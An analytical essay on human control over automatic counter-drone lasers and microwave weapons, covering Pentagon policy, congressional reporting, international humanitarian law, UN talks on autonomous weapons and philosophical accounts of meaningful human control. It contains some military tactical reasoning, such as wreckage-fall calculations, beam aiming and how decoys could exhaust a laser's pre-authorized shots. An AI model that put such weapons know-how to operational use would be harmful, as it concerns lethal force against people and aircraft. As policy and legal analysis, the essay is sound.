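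Horowitz is less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. If he is right, the Pentagon should reject a laser that often misses. But putting reliability first protects less against misidentification, since a laser can work perfectly and still burn a friendly drone, as the one at Fort Hancock did.

Others want the new version to clarify the definitions. Just Security recommends explaining how tightly bounded a specific target group has to be. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. The present directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so in a network such as Golden Dome, the Pentagon might review a laser but not the distant program that chose its target. The CSIS proposal would bring that program under the same rules,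 but it could also slow reviews, because engineers might have to retest the network whenever they connected a new radar.

### An unpublished targeting doctrine

A separate US targeting doctrine may also have changed the human role. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, relays a Bloomberg report of 25 June 2026 that the military approved a new edition in April without announcing it. Under the reported changes, commanders would oversee targets recommended by AI and could veto them, sometimes with only seconds to do so, instead of approving each engagement in advance. The latest public edition is from 2018.

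This is a second-hand account of an unreleased text, and a company blog may well have simplified it. If it is accurate, the doctrine is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's assurance in the same month that a human operator has always been in the loop. The doctrine would change air defence less than air strikes, because militaries have used supervised automatic fire against incoming weapons for decades. It could still influence how crews use lasers by making a veto seem like the normal form of human control, even when an operator has time to authorize each target.

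### What Congress can see

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but has not banned them. The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting laws. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the change. It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also report waivers.

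AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law also covers any later directive that replaces the present one. An automatic laser that defends a staffed base is exempt from the review, so it needs no waiver and the Pentagon does not have to send a notice. If the new directive widened the exemptions, Congress would learn of that change but might receive fewer notices about individual weapons.

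According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. A Senate committee approved these provisions over the summer, but by early December it was not clear whether the final bill would keep them.

Even if the bill's provisions survive, they may have little effect on drone defence. The bill does not define human judgment, and shooting down an approaching drone may not count as planning an attack. A requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons would be more useful, but it might miss cases like those in Texas, where people operated the laser. A requirement to report every shot at a friendly or unidentified object, whether a person or a machine selected it, would help Congress better compare human and automatic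 control.

### When a delay counts as a risk

Hegseth's counter-drone memos have increased the pressure to approve weapons quickly. In the first of this autumn's memos, dated 28 September, he told the officials who review counter-drone requests to treat delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He singled out safety reviews and permission to use radio frequencies. He also set a goal of cutting the approval time for tested software and networks from months to weeks or days.

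Some of this could save time without weakening human control. The counter-drone task force will keep a shared collection of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. If White Sands has tested how a laser affects an airliner's fuselage, another base should not have to repeat the test. But each base has to check conditions specific to its airspace, such as a flight path to a hospital. Radio-frequency reviews deserve special care for microwave weapons because interference with other people's electronics is one of their main dangers.

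Under the corrected memo of 5 November, officials must not only record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" but also report it to the task force. According to Vincent, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. The corrected memo also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel's help, and sends completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not explain the changes, and the memo's reported wording does not show whether the fielding review was related to the senior review of autonomous weapons.

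The memo has not been reported to repeal Directive 3000.09, although the directive is also a restriction that the Pentagon imposed on itself. Officials who think an automatic laser needs senior review can still insist on it, but they now have to report the delay as a risk. Officials who approve a laser without checking whether it can recognize friendly drones are not known to have to report that risk. The Pentagon could correct this imbalance by having officials record the expected harm from waiting and the expected harm from a mistaken shot on the same form. At Fort Hancock, the form would have included the chance that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, which might have prompted someone to call the agency and ask.

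## International law and the standards of other states

A crew operating an automatic laser must follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, even if the Pentagon exempts the weapon from its own senior review. The most detailed rules are in a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it, but its core rules bind them as customary law. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that shoots down an enemy drone in wartime is therefore carrying out an attack and must follow the same basic rules as a bomber pilot.

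### Four rules beside an airport and a hospital

| Rule | What it requires | Automatic laser near an airport | Microwave weapon near a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | The firing conditions must exclude airliners and civilian drones | The crew must be able to limit the effects to military targets |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Weigh the drone against pilots' eyesight and falling wreckage | Weigh the drones against failing ventilators and monitors |
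| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm | Use the camera and air traffic data, and avoid lines of fire that cross the approach path | Aim away from the building or use another weapon |
| Legal review | Before adopting a weapon, determine whether its use would ever be unlawful | Examine the recognition software and any automatic mode | Examine the effect on civilian electronics |

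A mistaken shot does not automatically break these rules, because its legality depends on the information reasonably available to the people responsible. But a laser's camera allows a check that a Patriot crew could not have made. In the earlier example of 30 drones and a medical helicopter, the laser stopped seven drones whether or not an operator approved every shot, so a commander who left out the operator would find it hard to argue that checking the targets was not feasible. That argument would be much stronger for a laser that needs only a second per drone, because approving each shot would let many drones through.

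Proportionality is the hardest rule to build into software, because there is no common unit for comparing a damaged hangar with a blinded pilot. Software can estimate where wreckage will land or which aircraft are in the line of fire, but a person has to decide how much risk to civilians a particular target justifies. Stopping a drone that is filming a runway could hardly justify endangering an airliner, while stopping one that is carrying explosives towards a crowded barracks might justify the risk of wreckage falling on an empty car park.

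Precautions can be precise. Suppose a hospital lies under a drone's path, 750 to 850 metres from the base. The drone approaches at 40 metres per second and a height of 100 metres, so it travels about 180 metres while falling. To keep the wreckage off the hospital, the crew must not disable the drone between 1,030 and 930 metres from the base. The drone crosses that stretch in 2.5 seconds, and a microwave crew could wait until it has passed. A laser crew cannot predict as exactly when the drone will fail. If its estimate could be wrong by 2 seconds either way, it must avoid a period of 6.5 seconds.

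A microwave crew also has to consider how high to aim. Suppose the drone is 1 kilometre away at a height of 60 metres, and the hospital is directly behind it, 2 kilometres from the weapon. A cone 10 degrees wide, centred on the drone, reaches the ground and covers the whole hospital. If the crew aims 4 degrees higher, the drone is still inside the cone, but the lower edge passes about 85 metres above the ground at the hospital. A real beam has no sharp edge, so the drone would receive less power and the hospital would still receive some. The crew should still aim higher if the weapon would still stop the drone.

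Lawyers disagree about whether equipment counts as damaged if it stops working but is not physically harmed, a question that also arises with cyberattacks. The answer matters more for equipment such as a clinic's telephones or an airport's booking system, which a microwave pulse might disable for an hour without injuring anyone. If a pulse stops a ventilator and the patient dies, the death counts as civilian harm in any case.

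The scope of the duty to review new weapons depends on what counts as part of a weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, a separate program may process the data, and a weapon elsewhere may fire. If these together count as one weapon system, a state may have to review equipment that is not ordinarily considered a weapon. CSIS has proposed a similarly broad scope for Pentagon reviews.

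### Who has to judge, and how early

The protocol gives the duty to check the target and weigh the harm to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". For an automatic laser, this could be the commander who set the firing conditions or the operator who switched it on. Software cannot take over the duty. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), affirms that the law imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines".

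A main dispute at the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, was whether these people can make the judgment before an attack. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout a system's operation. Using air defence as an example, the delegate said a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript rather than an official record.

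Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control. It said people must be able to apply a legal judgment to the system whenever the law calls for one. A judgment before activation may be enough, but not always, because commanders must take constant care to spare civilians and reassess when circumstances change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

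This reading fits air defence well. A commander may lawfully set a laser at dusk to fire at small, slow drones until dawn. If a hospital calls at midnight to say a helicopter is coming, the facts behind that order have changed, and the commander must be able to suspend it. During an attack that lasts 16 seconds, there may be no time for a new judgment, so the commander must set strict enough limits beforehand.

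Pakistan objected to relying on a commander's care, because a diligent commander could meet a duty to be careful even if the system provided no means of acting. The ability to act is a separate requirement, and it affects what engineers must build. The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". Under that wording, an army might buy a laser without a remote stop control and then argue that stopping it was not feasible. Pakistan's approach would make that argument much harder.

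Finland observed that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. A microwave weapon reaches that point when the pulse starts. A laser reaches it when the drone has absorbed enough energy to fail, but the beam can injure the eyes of a pilot behind the drone before then.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers does not cover them

A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It protects the naked eye and eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with vision below 20/200 using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what people with normal vision can read at 200 feet.

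An anti-drone laser generally falls outside the ban because it is designed to burn a machine. The protocol also expressly excludes blinding that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. This exclusion covers a laser used to dazzle a drone's camera. The ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, regardless of its power, so it prohibits even a weak laser built to blind soldiers.

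States that have joined the protocol must still take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people, including training their forces. Obvious precautions include a no-fire sector around an approach path and an interlock that detects aircraft behind the drone. A crew that fired knowing that a helicopter was in the beam could therefore breach this duty even if the laser itself was legal.

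A software update might also change a laser's legal status. If engineers added pilots' eyes to its list of aimpoints, blinding could become one of its combat functions, even with the same hardware. This is a good reason to repeat the legal review after changes to the aiming software. No similar treaty deals specifically with microwave weapons.

### Different rules at a border in peacetime

In peacetime, human rights law and national law govern the use of force. A commander in wartime may lawfully cause some civilian harm if it is not excessive. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC applies these limits to autonomous weapons aimed at people. A laser that destroys an empty drone does not use force against a person in the same way, but the authorities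 still have to protect people on the ground from falling wreckage and people in aircraft behind the drone from the beam.

An automatic laser is therefore much harder to justify against a smuggler's drone than against an attack drone in a war. Agents could often follow the smuggler's drone to its pilot or wait until it was over empty ground. A program that fires whenever a drone enters a sector allows for neither option unless someone has built it in.

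A 1984 amendment to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, also bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments adopted it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. How far it protects small civilian drones is unsettled, but it clearly protects an airliner that a weapon crew mistakes for a drone.

The rules that apply on the Mexican border are in dispute. The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, a view that many legal scholars reject. If they are right, the law of armed conflict did not govern either of the Texas shots. The CCW also applies only to armed conflict, so even a strong new agreement under it might not cover the lasers on the border.

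### What other governments mean by control

The table compares how several positions would apply to the laser that a commander sets at dusk to fire by itself. The last column is an interpretation, since none of these governments or organizations has published a ruling on that case.

| Government or organization | Position | Would it accept the laser? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | Probably, with tested limits |
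| NATO | Six principles, including the ability to disengage a system | Probably, if the unit can switch it off |
| Australia | Control is a means of complying with the law, not a separate duty | Yes, if its use would comply |
| Israel | People can exercise judgment through design, settings and activation | Yes |
| China | Human control is a core element but need not be constant | Probably |
| Belgium | Began from meaningful human control and wants mandatory measures | Only with firm limits |
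| ICRC | People must control the effects; targets must be military by nature | Against missiles, but probably not against commercial quadcopters |

Britain adopted its phrase in a 2022 policy on military AI. Like the American standard, the phrase does not specify when a person must act. The British delegate told the UN group that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law. On that view, a no-fire sector programmed into a laser helps control it even if nobody touches the weapon during an attack. People must still make the legal judgments that such controls put into effect.

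The principles NATO agreed in 2021 cover lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability, the closest of these to human control, includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are broad enough that allies with quite different firing rules can endorse them.

Australia told the group that it could not support wording that required the same control measures in all circumstances. Israel went further, objecting to a sentence that might require a human determination for each use and arguing that existing law is sufficient. Israel has a practical interest in this position because it operates Iron Dome and is preparing Iron Beam. The position would still not excuse a commander who set a laser to fire automatically without considering a nearby flight path, because the use itself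 must comply with the law.

China's position is less clear. Its delegate wanted the text to centre on human control, but opposed listing limits on scale, duration and area, and would have kept only the limit on target type. In a 2022 working paper, China had defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, requiring among other things that nobody can stop them once they have started. A laser that someone can switch off would not meet that definition. These diplomatic statements do not show how Chinese crews operate Silent Hunter.

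Many other states want stricter rules, but a widely cited statement that Brazil made on behalf of 42 states in September 2025 is weaker evidence of this than it may seem. Campaigners often associate that group with meaningful human control. In the passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group calls the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but does not define control. Belgium explained a year later that the draft's phrase, "human judgment and control", was already a compromise for states that had wanted meaningful human control.

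### Does the UN text cover weapons that attack only objects?

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later confirmed to a United Nations preparatory committee. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that, with no operator stepping in, can identify, select and engage targets and cause "loss of life" by doing so.

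The description probably covers a laser that an army uses only against drones, if the laser could also select a crewed helicopter and bring it down. In a reading recorded by the United Nations, the chair stressed that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A weak microwave device that can only make small drones land might not be covered. It is less clear whether deaths from falling wreckage count.

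The chair also clarified when human selection of targets means that a weapon no longer fits the description. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, not a category within which the system chooses its own targets. Pentagon policy makes nearly the same distinction but exempts many supervised defences from senior review, whereas paragraph 25 has no equivalent exemption.

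An earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS, dated December 2025, treated attacks on objects differently. Under it, a system could qualify even if it was used only to destroy objects, though the draft left open whether certain types of system would be excluded later. It also called on states to use these weapons only against "military objects". That restriction had been removed by July 2026, and the ICRC asked the group to restore it in a stricter form, which would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

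The ICRC reasons that such objects are much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A commercial quadcopter is more like the bus than the missile, because it becomes a military objective when the enemy uses it, and the same model may belong to a farmer the next day. The ICRC's rule would therefore allow automatic fire at mortar rounds and purpose-built attack drones, but probably not at the small commercial drones that lasers are best at stopping.

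Supporters of an exemption for defensive systems can cite Singapore's argument about time and the low risk of mistaking an incoming shell for anything civilian. They can add that states which already rely on automatic defences are unlikely to join a treaty that threatens those defences. Opponents can point out that crews of several air defence systems have mistaken crewed aircraft for missiles, and that a state could call almost any weapon defensive.

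A full exemption seems unnecessary, because the rules could cover these weapons without banning them. The earlier draft would have required limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, which a careful commander would set for an automatic laser anyway. After the chair removed the limit on engagements, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC tried in September to restore it, while Denmark welcomed its removal. That limit, like a cap on pre-authorized shots, would restrain a laser far more than a microwave weapon. A limit on the volume of air affected would work better for microwave weapons.

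Views also differ on the force of the agreed text. Turkey joined the consensus but recorded that the references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text of the same report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

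### Two more years of talks

At the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not give it a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and will decide later whether the instrument should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

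The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few can block the rest. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". That fairly describes air defence, where Britain and the US Army both hope to field new lasers before the two years are up. Until states agree on something more, the existing law of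 armed conflict and each country's own policy will govern how crews use these lasers in war.

The United States and China may have reached a separate understanding the same month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

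An earlier understanding, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, had firmer support because both governments published statements of it in November 2024. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but no agreed text defines them. "Involved" could mean that an operator approves every laser shot, or that a commander switched on the laser the evening before.

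## Whether control exercised before an attack is meaningful

A commander who switches on an automatic laser in the evening has made a decision about the use of force. People disagree about whether that decision gives the commander meaningful control over a shot at three in the morning. For example, the order in the earlier helicopter case lets a laser fire by itself, up to ten times before dawn, at small drones flying below 150 metres and slower than 50 metres per second.

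### What the original accounts ask for

Article 36, a British organization that seeks legal limits on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. The organization wanted human control over every individual attack and set three requirements. The people responsible must have information about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object is a target. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

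Article 36 wrote that setting a weapon's parameters in advance "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, a British minister justified automatic defences by telling Parliament that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters", according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

Whether the commander's order gives meaningful control over the laser depends on whether it covers one attack or several. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several targets, but not that one decision can cover several attacks that each need timely consideration. Ten shots at one swarm within a minute look like one attack, but ten shots at lone drones over a night look like ten attacks, none of which the commander has considered individually. The order would come much closer to meeting Article 36's standard if an operator switched the laser to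 automatic only after a swarm had appeared on the radar.

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". The shorter phrase can also mean control over the weapon as a whole, which the commander has as long as someone can switch the laser off.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), written for a UN meeting, calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a capacity for timely intervention, and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene. An interlock that cuts off a laser beam, or blocks a microwave pulse before it starts, could therefore count as timely intervention.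 But it can respond only to dangers it detects, such as an aircraft that broadcasts its position.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about who decides and when. They want human legal judgment on each attack at the tactical level, so a general at a distant headquarters cannot make that judgment for a whole region. The user must also start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and the commander's information at dusk may be badly out of date by three in the morning.

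They also warn that armed forces could weaken the requirement by stretching the meaning of "attack". Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Swedish research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, say an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. On that view, the whole night could count as one attack, and a single judgment at dusk might seem to cover it.

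Boulanin and colleagues guard against this by limiting the target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. They also call for control of the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away, and for supervision by people who can intervene. Together, these measures should give the user "reasonable certainty" about what the weapon will do in that place. The order at dusk has a defined target and a fixed place, but ten hours is a long time and the order does not provide for a supervisor.

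For supervision they cite a formula from research on military robots:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this formula, one laser on one truck would need three people, and three such trucks would need seven. The formula is only a rough guide for lasers, but it suggests that one operator approving targets for three lasers, as in an earlier example, has too much to do.

### Reasons and responsibility

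*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing, based on philosophical work on when people are responsible for their own actions.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies failed to do this because it had learned to look for snow in the background. A laser that identifies hostile drones by size, speed and height could fail in a similar way, because those features are common among hostile drones but do not make a drone hostile. The test is whether the laser would have held its fire if the same drone had belonged to the border police, and under the order at dusk it would not have.

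A commander can partly fix this without changing the laser. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. A base could similarly keep friendly drones on the ground at night. A small, slow drone flying at that time is much more likely to be hostile, though it could still be a lost hobby drone.

Tracing requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Nobody meets this condition if the engineers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software.

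Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows a person to exercise control through decisions made well before an event. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. A commander can likewise be responsible for an attack at three in the morning because of a choice made at dusk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this reasoning to respond to the scholar Roorda, who argues that NATO's targeting procedures can preserve control even if no operator takes part in the attack itself. They agree that control does not require a person to be close to the event, but doubt that following the procedures ensures commanders understand such weapons. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would first have to assess, including whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether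 staff could switch the weapon off immediately.

### The argument for deciding in advance

The case for early control combines points made by Horowitz, the British minister and Singapore's delegate to the UN talks. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat is too fast for a person to judge each case.
2. The targets are machines.
3. A commander can foresee what will meet the conditions.
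4. Setting the conditions is therefore a sufficient exercise of human judgment.

Whether the threat is too fast depends largely on when the defenders detect it. In the earlier examples, an operator had 2.5 seconds to judge a drone that appeared at 600 metres, but 37.5 seconds to judge a lone drone detected at 2 kilometres. The order given at dusk applies equally to both. A better order would let the laser fire without the operator's approval only if the operator had less than, say, 3 seconds to judge the threat, and would require approval otherwise. For a group, the software would also have to allow for the drones ahead in the queue.

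The commander would still have to decide whether the weapon fires if nobody answers within the 37.5 seconds, by which time the lone drone is 500 metres away. Firing by default would be reasonable during a war in which drones attack the base every night, and holding fire would be reasonable if the base is next to a training area for friendly drones.

Saying that the targets are machines describes what the commander intends, but the laser may also fire at a person. In several of the accidents described earlier, crews mistook crewed aircraft for missiles. The speed limit in the order protects a medical helicopter in fast flight, but not a paraglider, which travels at about 10 metres per second and often below 150 metres. Only the word "small" protects the paraglider's pilot, and that protection depends on how the software interprets a weak radar echo. Boulanin and colleagues worry less about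 weapons that attack typical military objects than about weapons that attack objects civilians also use, which often include small drones.

A commander's ability to foresee what will meet the conditions declines with time. Suppose unplanned friendly flights cross the area at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance of at least one during an order is:

chance = 1 − e^(−hours ÷ 20)

This gives a chance of 39% for a ten-hour order, 5% for a one-hour order, and about 0.06% for a single attack of 42.5 seconds. Replacing one long order with ten short ones reduces the total risk only if the commander gets new information at each renewal, for example by calling the hospital and the border police.

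An enemy can use decoys to exploit the conditions. One who learned of the ten-shot limit could send ten cheap foam drones at nine in the evening and the armed ones at midnight. The limit, which restrains a faulty laser, would then leave the base undefended until someone renewed the order. An enemy could also fly a decoy in front of a friendly aircraft to draw the beam towards the aircraft. In both cases, the commander would have correctly foreseen the target but not the consequences of shooting at it.

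The conclusion therefore does not follow even if all three premises are true. The premises concern what the laser will fire at, but the commander is also responsible for what happens afterwards. Suppose a fire alarm at two in the morning empties a barracks onto a sports field 320 metres from the point the laser is defending. A hostile drone meets every condition, and the laser disables it 500 metres out, at a height of 100 metres. The drone travels about 180 metres further as it falls and lands among the soldiers. A person who knew about the crowd could have fired earlier, so that the drone fell short of the field.

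DiNapoli describes a similar problem in attacks on people. He imagines an armed drone that lawfully fires at enemy fighters and kills some bystanders, when waiting one more block would have spared all the bystanders. A program that follows the rules may not check whether firing later would kill fewer bystanders.

The argument for relying on control exercised before an attack is strongest for mortar rounds, which are fast, carry nobody and look unlike anything else in the sky. An order to shoot them down for a few minutes in cleared airspace can be a sufficient exercise of judgment. The argument is weakest for slow drones, which lasers mostly shoot at, because they are easily confused with friendly drones and a crew often has time to assess them. An order covering a whole night of drones can be sufficient only if someone on duty keeps the information behind it up to date and can suspend it.

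### A veto that comes too late

Critics of early control can reply that even a supervisor on duty may have no real power. DiNapoli quotes a former operator of an Army gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, who said that the operator "just presses the button" that authorizes the weapon to track and destroy the projectile. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a legitimate decision to kill must be made by a trained, well-informed and accountable person with enough time to deliberate. A supervisor who has two seconds to veto a shot does not meet that standard.

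DiNapoli replies that people can control a system without controlling each result. The gun's programmers decided what counts as a threat, and its supervisor can stop it if it performs badly. He compares this to making popcorn in a microwave oven, where nobody controls the individual kernels but anyone can stop the oven when they start to burn.

Stopping the weapon after its first mistake works fairly well for a laser that fires at one target at a time, because it protects everything else the laser might have hit. It works badly for a microwave weapon, which can hit dozens of aircraft with its first pulse. Even with a laser, stopping after the first mistake is too late to protect the crew if that mistake was firing at a crewed helicopter.

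### Who answers for a mistaken shot

Another objection is that a person with little real control may still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. DiNapoli's example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system is known to have faced consequences.

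Early control could make blame fairer, because a signed order shows who chose the conditions. DiNapoli argues that responsibility should rest with whoever exercised control, whether as a designer, an operator or a supervisor. In his example, a drone attacks the wrong man. If the description of the target was too broad, the people who supplied it are primarily responsible. If the drone misread a correct description, responsibility may lie with its designers and testers. The table applies the same approach to a laser.

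| Cause of the mistaken shot | Who should answer first | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The order allowed fire at any small drone while friendly drones were flying | The commander who set the conditions | The order and the flight schedule |
| The software measured the speed of a helicopter wrongly | The designers and testers | Sensor recordings and test results |
| The software could never recognize paragliders, and nobody told the crew | Those who approved the laser and trained the crew | Approval and training records |
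| A hospital reported a flight, but nobody suspended the order | The officer on duty | The telephone log |
| The supervisor had two seconds to notice the error | Those who designed the procedure | The event log |

A single accident may have several of these causes, and officials may keep the evidence secret. The law also holds commanders responsible for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes only if they had effective control over those subordinates. Roff and Moyes warn that a commander might use this as a defence, by treating an automatic weapon as a kind of subordinate that nobody could control. They prefer to treat the weapon as a tool, which leaves responsibility with its users. This seems right for the laser, because a commander who cannot control its effects should not have switched it on.

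### From defending a ship to hunting bombers

Article 36 warned in 2013 that automatic ship defences could start a "slippery slope" towards weapons with less human control. It quoted British military doctrine that called letting a drone fire based on its own sensor data "only a small technical step" from having it report targets to a person. The unspoken standard that worries Bode and Watts could spread in a similar way, since at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems.

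Horowitz's defence of US policy extends the reasoning from the Phalanx gun to a missile that finds its own target after launch, and then to an uncrewed aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. In each case he treats a commander's authorization as the exercise of human judgment. The uncrewed aircraft may search a large area for a long time, so its commander knows much less about the eventual shot than the operator who switches a Phalanx to automatic during an attack.

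The best reply is that rules can require the features that make automatic defence acceptable. A Phalanx protects one ship, works at short range and fires at things coming towards it. A rule that required those features would exclude the bomber hunter. Horowitz himself expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight, because ground combat is more varied. The US military has used Phalanx for decades and is not known to have authorized an offensive autonomous weapon.

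That record is decent evidence that the slide is not inevitable. But a rule that exempts weapons simply for being "defensive" would be much easier to stretch. A truck-mounted laser that accompanies advancing troops still defends them, but its surroundings change every hour, and its crew may know nothing about the local hospital's flights.

### When a human check costs lives

Defenders of automatic fire have an objection of their own. A human check that causes delay without adding information lets more drones through and protects nobody. Counting only expected deaths, approval of each shot is worth its delay if:

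chance of a wrong target × chance the operator catches it × deaths from the wrong shot > extra drones let through × deaths per drone

In the earlier example, approval let one extra drone through. Suppose such a drone kills one person on average, a helicopter carries four people, and the operator would recognize the helicopter nine times out of ten. Approval then saves lives on balance only if the chance that a helicopter is among the targets exceeds about 28%, which is far higher than a commander would normally expect during an attack. If the operator sees only the software's label, the chance of catching the error is close to zero, and approval cannot save lives on balance however likely it is that a helicopter is present.

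By contrast, when a lone drone is detected at 2 kilometres, waiting for approval lets no extra drone through, so even a tiny chance of catching a mistake makes the wait worthwhile. The calculation gives equal weight to soldiers' and civilians' lives, unlike the law of armed conflict, and leaves out injuries such as damage to a pilot's eyes.

A commander can often avoid the choice by checking before an attack instead of during it. Calling the hospital every hour doesn't use any of the laser's time during an attack, and it may provide better information than a blurred camera image. This is a strong argument for control before an attack, but only if that control continues after the order is signed.

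### DiNapoli's proposal for US policy

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to explicitly adopt meaningful human control for its use of AI in targeting, and says his arguments apply equally to missile defence. He defines control as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this by designing and testing the system, operating it, or supervising it. If they do less in one of these roles, they must do more in another.

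The US government has long opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, since operators cannot recall some missiles after launch. DiNapoli thinks the government has understood "control" too narrowly, as steering by hand, and he rejects definitions that always require a person to be able to intervene. He believes the Pentagon already practises meaningful human control through its testing, operating and oversight rules, and that it could influence what other countries mean by the term by adopting it.

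Under DiNapoli's definition, a thoroughly tested laser could be under meaningful control all night with nobody watching. Boulanin and colleagues disagree, because they do not accept earlier human involvement as a substitute for control measures at the point of use. DiNapoli's case for trading human control during use for testing beforehand is convincing for tasks such as holding the beam on a propeller, where good engineering can replace manual control, but much less so for deciding whose drone is in the beam. Tests can show how the laser responds to a helicopter, but not whether a hospital has just sent for one.

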